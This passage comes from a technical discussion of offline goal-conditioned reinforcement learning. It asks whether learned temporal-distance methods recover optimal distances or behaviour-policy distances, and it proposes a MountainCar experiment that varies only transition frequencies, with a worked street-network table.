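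Errors in the distances can still hurt performance when slack is weighted heavily. The error bound in *NFTR* includes a penalty for slack on the best subgoals. This penalty is zero if the distances are optimal, or if they are all twice as long, but uneven errors can create slack where there should be none. In the medium ant maze with stitch data, raising κ from 0 to 5 lowered success from 81% to 31%. That maze is deterministic, so a subgoal on a shortest route would have no slack if the distances were exact. The large drop suggests they were not. The full method also does worse than plain HIQL with the humanoid, scoring 50% instead of 89% in the medium maze with navigate data.

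### An experiment that varies only the frequencies

To find out whether a method learns optimal distances or those of the policy that collected the data, researchers would have to examine the learned distances themselves. The most direct experiment would fix the environment and the set of recorded transitions, change only how often each transition appears, and compare the learned distances with exact ones.

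Existing tests cover parts of this. MountainCar is small enough to compute exact distances, but Wang and colleagues used only one dataset, collected by a random policy. Comparing navigate with stitch data changes the length of the trajectories and which transitions they contain, as well as how often those transitions occur.

The street network shows what the experiment could reveal. Add the trip A → B → C → G again, so that drivers from A reach C in either two steps or four. Then vary the share who take the short way. If each method worked as a lookup table with γ = 0.9, and both kinds of trip supplied training examples in proportion to their number, the distance from A to C would be:

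| Method | Half take the short way | One in ten takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Quasimetric RL with exact constraints | 2 | 2 |
| Temporal Metric Distillation, as in its theorem | 2 | 2 |
| Transitive RL, κ = 0.7 | 2.56 | 3.55 |
| MQE | 2.71 | 3.32 |
| Contrastive learning | 2.95 | 3.78 |

The optimal distance is 2 in both columns, so any difference between them comes from the behaviour policy. These results are for ideal versions of the losses. With the real training losses, the distances from Quasimetric RL and Temporal Metric Distillation might also differ between columns, because Quasimetric RL's practical loss allows some excess on each step and Temporal Metric Distillation never phases out its contrastive term.

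Researchers could run a full version in MountainCar with two or more drivers of different skill. They would copy whole trips in different proportions, such as 1 to 1, 9 to 1 and 999 to 1, because copying single transitions would break up the trajectories that most of these methods need. They would keep the number of training updates the same. Rarity alone should not then explain a missed shortcut, because at the settings Wang and colleagues used, training would draw even a transition that makes up one in 200,000 about 10,000 times.

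For each mix, the researchers could compute the optimal and behaviour distances exactly and see where the learned distance falls between them. They should also record how often the action with the smallest learned distance is the best one, and how often the agent reaches the goal. MountainCar has only three actions, so an agent can compare them directly, without a policy network or an imitation term. Repeating the experiment with a trained policy and several values of α would show how much of the behaviour policy's influence returns when a policy is trained.

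If chance decides which way a car leaves B, copying trips changes the apparent odds and therefore the correct distance. The researchers would have to vary how often drivers choose each action while keeping the outcomes of each action in the same proportions. A method that recovers the optimal distance should then give the same distance for every mix of drivers, and a different one when the odds of an action's outcomes change.
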